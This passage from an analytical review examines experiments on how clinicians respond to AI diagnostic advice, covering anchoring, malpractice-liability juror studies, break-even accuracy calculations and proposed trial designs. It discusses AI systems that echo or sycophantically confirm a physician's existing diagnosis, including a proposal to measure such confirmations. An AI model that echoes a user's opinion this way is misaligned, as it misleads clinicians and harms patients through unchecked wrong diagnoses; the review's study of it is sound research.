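| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with a heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four comparison images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the method's overall accuracy, but that figure covers only the X-rays that the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, its accuracy is about 55%, against 52% for the diagnosis alone. Each figure in the table has a standard error of about six points, so the method's advantage could easily be due to chance. The comparison images also made no visible difference when the AI was wrong, which is when checking matters most.

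The wrong advice did no visible harm either, which Solomon and colleagues attribute to physicians relying on their own expertise. That may be right, but physicians read only a quarter of those X-rays correctly without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. They could also have replaced their own mistakes with the AI's without changing the percentage of correct readings.

I suspect the method has a more basic weakness because the images illustrate only the AI's diagnosis. A patient's X-ray can look like four examples of fluid but even more like four examples of something else. Showing examples of the main rival diagnosis as well would be a fairer test. Without them, a radiologist who has made the same mistake as the AI sees four pictures of the condition she already has in mind, and will probably find some resemblance.

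### "If I had all the time in the world"

Bach and colleagues asked ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark about such measures, which these doctors would have to use. The doctors screen photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for damage that can lead to blindness. Since 2018, an AI has outlined signs of bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and coloured each image green, yellow or red according to how many it found. Patients wait at the hospital during the screening, which the doctor has an hour to finish.

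The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them work. When the AI labelled every image green, doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each instead of 15. Healthy retinas may be quicker to judge even without a label, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. But doctors said they sped up because of the green labels. One had seen a large tumour in an image that the AI, which checks only for signs of diabetic damage, had labelled green. Several used the colours to check their own reading and found it reassuring when the AI agreed. Two were unsure what some or all of the colours meant.

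Bach and colleagues then built a prototype with three measures against anchoring. It hid the AI's findings until the doctor had entered an assessment. If she found something abnormal, it asked her to write down why. If only the AI had found something, the prototype showed her the finding and let her reconsider. When neither had found anything, a banner told her so. The researchers included the banner because doctors had found agreement reassuring. That is an odd choice for a tool against bias, because a doctor who overlooked the tumour would have seen the banner too. The banner did, however, name the two kinds of damage the AI had looked for.

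Of the six ophthalmologists who tried the prototype, three thought it would make them more accurate, and three could not imagine being more accurate than they already were. One of the first three called it the optimal way to work if she had "all the time in the world", but said that "efficiency is king today" and objected that she would have to study every image as if it were new. Each patient has ten images, so if hiding the colours brought the time per image back to 15 seconds, a healthy patient would take 100 seconds longer, and 36 healthy patients would take an extra hour.

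The doctors also disliked writing justifications, which repeated what they already put in the patient's record. Four of the six thought the prompt to reconsider would help most in avoiding a missed finding. The prompt interrupts them only when the AI has found something they haven't. Not everyone wanted to be corrected by this particular AI, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. All six thought the measures would be good for trainees.

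Nobody measured accuracy, so the interviews can't show which half of the group was right. The worry about time may be overstated for other kinds of work. Bach and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's reading took no longer than those who saw it straight away. Bach and colleagues suggest switching the measures on only periodically, which one ophthalmologist had welcomed as a way to stay alert during long screening sessions.

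### Malpractice risk for doctors who disagree

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article of 23 November, reported on a mock-juror study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers recruited 1,334 members of the public and gave each one a story about a radiologist facing a lawsuit. The radiologist had missed either a brain bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage, or a lung cancer, and the patient died. Each participant read one of five versions, assigned at random, and judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

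| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

It can be reasonable to judge a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning more harshly than one working alone, since the warning gave her an extra chance to catch the bleed. But a radiologist reading a flagged scan doesn't know, as the jurors did, whether the warning is correct. If half of the AI's alarms are false, overruling one may be sensible. Jurors who learned about the false alarms were far more forgiving in the brain-bleed case but only slightly more forgiving in the cancer case.

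Liability can give clinicians a reason to agree with an AI even when it is wrong. Suppose the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist, correctly, sees none. If she goes along with the AI and orders another scan, the cost falls mostly on the patient and whoever pays. If she overrules it, she takes a small risk of missing a bleed that the AI flagged, which is the kind of error jurors punish most. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that doctors order to protect themselves. The pressure is weaker when the radiologist finds something and the AI does not, because she can act on her own finding with little legal risk.

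In the table, jurors judged the radiologist about the same when the AI had also missed the abnormality as when there was no AI, so its agreement gave her little protection and no new reason to look again. Only a third blamed her for the missed bleed once they heard that the AI's all-clears were wrong just 1% of the time. That low error rate is a fair excuse if the AI read the scan independently, but it would be a poor one if the AI had seen her opinion first and repeated it. Someone would need to explain this difference to jurors.

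Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment that tested whether the radiologist's routine affects jurors' verdicts. It used the brain-bleed story with 282 mock jurors, and the AI always flagged the scan. Nearly 75% decided against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the flag, but only 53% did so if she had also read it beforehand, close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. Liability concerns may therefore be a reason to have the clinician read first, even though the trials of that order found no gain in accuracy. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether the extra reading would protect her when the AI also misses the abnormality.

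### Legal cover for following bad advice

The same incentive appears in experiments on treatment. In 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran a survey experiment for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), in which American adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor then gave one or the other. The treatment harmed her in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), with American and German adults and with German physicians. German judges rely on court-appointed experts from the medical profession. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

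| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose: AI advised it / advised against it | Nonstandard dose: AI advised it / advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 / 4.55 | 5.09 / 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 / 5.03 | 5.16 / 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 / 4.94 | 4.80 / 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 / 5.79 | 6.07 / 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

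In each pair, the doctor gave the same dose and the patient came to the same harm, so the difference in ratings shows the effect of the AI's support. Among Americans, that effect was 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held up, but the effect was about a third of its earlier size. Attitudes may have changed, or the two survey companies may have supplied different kinds of people. Tobia and colleagues point out that their participants rated doctors who had followed bad advice as the most reasonable.

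These are judgments by individuals who read a short scenario without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury. The judgments also don't show that doctors change their decisions for fear of a lawsuit, though Tacconelli and colleagues think hospital policies and insurers could pass that fear on to them.

According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, called in November 2026 for laws that protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended. The association also wants AI companies to disclose performance data, which could help doctors who overrule an unreliable system, if jurors respond to error rates as they did in the brain-bleed story. The shield would mostly help doctors who followed the AI, because a radiologist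 who overruled a correct warning could hardly blame the product for the harm. Unless lawmakers also protect reasonable disagreement, the shield would make agreeing with the AI even safer legally.

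## What test cases can say about real patients

The jurors in the malpractice experiments judged fictional radiologists, and most clinicians in the diagnostic experiments worked on invented cases or the cases of past patients. A tool that does well on such cases may have no effect on a ward, as happened with an older diagnostic aid.

Isabel Pro, a program that predates ChatGPT, lists diseases to consider after a physician types in signs and symptoms. In a 2016 meta-analysis, its suggestions had an estimated accuracy of 89%, the highest of the programs compared. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,204 adults who came to four Swiss emergency departments with abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. Each department alternated between periods with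 and without the program. The researchers counted a patient as being at risk of a poor diagnosis if, within 14 days, the patient needed unplanned care, received a different diagnosis or died, or if the patient was moved from a ward to intensive care within a day of arrival.

That happened to 18% of patients in both groups (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). The program is supposed to broaden the list of diseases a physician considers, yet 79% of patients in the program group left with no recorded diagnosis besides the main one, compared with 78% in the other group. One reason for the similar results may be that the residents discussed every patient with a senior physician, who could have caught the same mistakes.

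### What a vignette leaves out

Hautz and colleagues point out that a physician working through a vignette can make only reasoning mistakes, because somebody else has already collected the facts. In an emergency department she has to collect them herself, a few at a time, while looking after several patients and dealing with interruptions. In a vignette about the man with chest pain, she would read that his blood pressure is 30 points lower in the left arm, but on a real shift she would have to think of measuring it in both arms.

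Studies that use complete vignettes probably underestimate how common false confirmation is in practice, because the vignettes always include the decisive fact, which a physician's notes may omit.

Some researchers have tried to fix this. In a trial registered in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, physicians receive the patient's complaint and list their initial diagnoses before they can ask questions. Syfrah, a website that reproduces the registry record, describes the format as validated against "standard patient" designs, which normally use actors trained to play patients.

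The stakes are also lower with simulated patients. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, medical students and emergency residents volunteered to order scans for simulated patients online, and an ethics board exempted the study from review partly because it posed so little risk. With real patients, fear of causing harm might make clinicians check the AI's answer more carefully, while a full waiting room might make them check it less, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. People who volunteer for a study of AI are probably also keener on it than their colleagues. In the Swiss trial, by contrast, the participants were the physicians on duty, and nurses reminded them at least twice if they had not used the program.

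Finally, researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. Planting errors in half the vignettes, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is an efficient way to learn how physicians respond to bad advice, but the average result then depends on the chosen error rate.

### Where gains equal losses

The melanoma counts show how strongly it depends on that rate. Wies and colleagues reported how many answers clinicians kept and changed in each of the four starting situations, which gives these rates of change:

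| First answer | AI's answer | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 55.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 43.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.7% |

The clinicians' first answers were right 66.2% of the time. Call the AI's accuracy q, and assume for now that its mistakes have nothing to do with theirs. As a share of all cases:

Wrong answers put right = 0.338 × [0.554q + 0.127(1 − q)]

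Right answers spoiled = 0.662 × [0.068q + 0.438(1 − q)]

The two are equal when q is about 64%. Below that, these clinicians would do better without the AI. At the AI's real accuracy of 80%, the formulas give a gain of 6.6 percentage points, close to the 6.4 points that the clinicians actually gained. An AI that was right 90% of the time would add about 10 points, and one that was right half the time would cost about 5. The same clinicians, reacting in the same way, could therefore produce a trial that condemns the AI or one that recommends it. (Their reactions might change if the AI were wrong half the time, though most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not report noticing that theirs had failed.)

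The clinicians and the AI tended to misjudge the same spots, so the assumption that their mistakes were unrelated is false, but this has little effect on the clinicians' accuracy. If 100 of the AI's mistakes were moved from spots the clinicians had judged correctly to spots they had misjudged, the clinicians would miss about 43 corrections but keep about 37 right answers that they would otherwise have changed because of the AI. The actual overlap reduced their right answers by only about three in 1,508, and an overlap of the same strength would raise the break-even point by less than one percentage point.

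The near balance exists only because these clinicians accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Clinicians who were good at rejecting wrong advice would lose much more from an AI that shared their mistakes, because they would miss its corrections and wrong advice would rarely have changed their correct answers anyway.

Echoing does more damage. If the AI always repeated the clinician's answer, then at the rates in the table, clinicians would change 68 right answers to wrong ones and correct 64 wrong ones, so the gain of 6.4 points would become a loss of about 0.2. That loss probably just reflects clinicians answering inconsistently from one reading to the next. An AI that repeated the clinician in a random half of cases would add about 3 points. Measured on its own, the AI that always echoed would be 66% accurate, above the break-even point, yet it would be useless. These estimates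 exclude the effects of extra confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

Real clinicians may also be right more often than the dermatologists were. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 15% of adults on general medical wards, with harm to 83% of those affected. That figure covers a whole hospital stay, so first diagnoses are presumably wrong more often. The better the clinicians are, the better the AI has to be:

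| First answers that are right | AI accuracy needed, at the melanoma rates | AI accuracy needed if clinicians never change an answer the AI agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 64% | 61% |
| 75% | 77% | 70% |
| 85% | 93% | 82% |
| 90% | Even a perfect AI would do harm | 88% |

The middle column gives an absurd result in the last row because it assumes that clinicians abandon 7% of the right answers the AI agrees with. People who judge the same photograph weeks apart may do that, but a physician who remembers her patient usually won't. The right-hand column is a better guide to hospitals, and it roughly follows a simple rule: if clinicians are about equally likely to change their answers in response to right and wrong advice, the AI has to be about as accurate as they are.

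### A chatbot before the specialist

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes before their appointment. PreA wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients without PreA.

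Tao and colleagues worried that specialists would simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. Using 876 notes in all, they trained a classifier to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from the rest, and it did no better than chance (p = 0.81). The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ detectably either. Tao and colleagues call these results compelling evidence against direct adoption.

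The classifier result is good evidence that specialists didn't copy the text, though copying was awkward anyway because the report appeared on the patient's phone. It is much weaker evidence that the diagnoses had no influence. A specialist who took a diagnosis from the report would write it in her own words, and if she did so for one patient in twenty, a classifier trained on a few hundred notes would probably miss it. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, which suggests the diagnoses did have some influence. The suggestions may mostly have reassured them, which wouldn't show up in the notes.

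The trial provides little evidence about whether AI confirms wrong diagnoses. PreA gave its opinion first and never saw the specialist's, so the main risk was that specialists would anchor on PreA's opinion. The specialists recorded no diagnosis before reading the report, and nobody established which final diagnoses were right. PreA's diagnoses matched the specialists' in 66.7% of the cases that experts reviewed and rarely conflicted with them (most of the other notes were blank). Where they matched, both could have been right or both wrong, and the specialist may have followed PreA.

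Physicians in a smaller study were more willing to say that an AI had influenced them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic talk to AMIE, a Google system, and sent the transcript and AMIE's list of diagnoses to the physician before the visit. Physicians who had read the material completed 44 surveys, and in 57% of them said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the doctors supervising the chats warned about anchoring. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

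### Children's X-rays

The paediatric evidence is closer to the question because the physicians answered before they saw the AI's opinion. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, collected 1,672 consecutive X-ray examinations from a children's emergency department in Leipzig. Three residents with three months to two years of experience reading children's X-rays judged each examination first unaided and then with a commercial fracture detector. The patients and the AI's errors were real, but the residents had no time limit and read the images retrospectively, so their answers did not affect any child's treatment.

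With the AI, the residents corrected their first diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%, which raised their accuracy from 87.5% to 90.1%. The AI alone was 87% accurate. Because it was no more accurate than the residents, its advice should have left their accuracy roughly unchanged if they had responded as the dermatologists did, so they must have been better than the dermatologists at telling good advice from bad. If their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, they accepted about 38% of its advice when it was right and they were wrong, but only about 13% when it was wrong and they were right.

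The software probably made this easier. It draws a box around each suspected fracture, which a resident can inspect, and adds a question mark to uncertain ones. Ninety percent of its false alarms had that question mark. The residents also knew the child's history and examination findings, and they had been unsure of most of the answers they changed.

The published figures don't separate the mistakes that the residents shared with the AI from the ones it contradicted, but they do limit how many could have been shared. The AI missed 60 of the 936 fractures, while the residents missed an average of 129 alone and 100 with its help. At least 40 of those 100 were therefore fractures that the AI had marked and the resident still rejected. At most 60 were fractures that both had missed, where an unmarked image could have reassured the resident. The study had no group that looked twice without AI,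 so it is impossible to say whether reassurance caused any of those misses.

### Randomizing what the model sees

A decisive trial would need the physician to record her working diagnosis before seeing any AI output, and would then randomize whether the model received it. For example, an emergency physician might examine a patient and enter "heart attack". For a third of patients, the software would send the model the chart and her diagnosis. For another third, it would remove the diagnosis before sending the chart, and she would see a reply in the same format. For the rest, she would get no reply and be asked to reconsider, to measure the effect of a second look. The researchers would not need to plant any errors, because a real model will make some anyway.

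Removing the physician's typed diagnosis still leaves other signs of what people suspect, such as the triage nurse's "probably heart" and the order for a troponin test. If the researchers keep these signs in both versions, the trial measures only what the typed diagnosis adds, which may be less than the full effect of the physician's opinion.

The software should also generate and store the reply that the physician does not see. Comparing the two replies, each generated several times because answers vary, would show for which patients the model agreed only because it had read her diagnosis. Almost no trial with clinicians has isolated these sycophantic confirmations. Randomization can affect only patients whose two replies differ, so restricting the analysis to them would make it far more sensitive than comparing all patients.

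The accuracy of the final diagnosis is the hardest thing to measure. Hautz and colleagues compared patients' diagnoses on leaving the emergency department with their diagnoses 14 days later, and *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* examines this approach further with the same patients. But a wrong diagnosis looks correct under this approach if nobody revisits it. If an AI's agreement stops physicians from looking further, fewer wrong diagnoses will change within 14 days, and an assistant that echoes physicians will seem better than one that doesn't.

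In the Boston study, no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and their physicians could have read AMIE's list before making it. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher among these patients, perhaps because they had simpler illnesses or because some physicians had adopted its answer. In a decisive trial, reviewers who did not know the patient's group would judge each case from test results and the later course of the illness. A random sample of patients would also get a standard further examination, whether or not anyone doubted the diagnosis.

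The second outcome is which further tests physicians order after reading the reply. The type of test would matter because a CT scan can reveal a torn aorta and a repeat troponin test can't. If physicians order fewer tests that could overturn their diagnosis when the model agrees with it, they are relying on that agreement as evidence. This is harmless if the model reached its answer independently and was right, so the researchers would have to look at testing and accuracy together.

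Studies of patients' outcomes need the most patients. At the melanoma rates, an AI that repeated the clinician's diagnosis half the time would leave final accuracy about 3 points below that of an independent AI. Detecting that difference would take about 6,000 patients in the two AI groups, and more once the analysis allows for each physician treating many of them. Diagnostic risk, by the Swiss measure, is common enough to be a useful outcome, but detecting a fall from 18% to 16% would take about 11,000 patients. Most hospitals have too few patients to detect changes in rarer events, as Agweyu and colleagues found at Penda Health.

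### Trials under way

Researchers have registered or announced several trials that move closer to real care. *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) describes a trial at a Chinese hospital that gives some patients a chatbot before their visit and measures its effect on physicians' decisions. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) is a registered field experiment, due to finish in February 2026, on how physicians react when patients share diagnostic suggestions during online consultations. Google Research announced a randomized study with Included Health, a US remote care provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

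A trial in China compares an AI agent, a language model and ordinary practice for diagnosis at hospital admission, with physicians of every level of seniority. Tundra Space's *Effects of Agent-assisted, LLM-assisted and Traditional Workflows on Diagnosis and Management Planning*, a copy of the registry record, lists the trial's cases as simulated. The public descriptions of these four trials, and of the staged vignette trial in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, do not mention randomizing whether the model sees the clinician's diagnosis.
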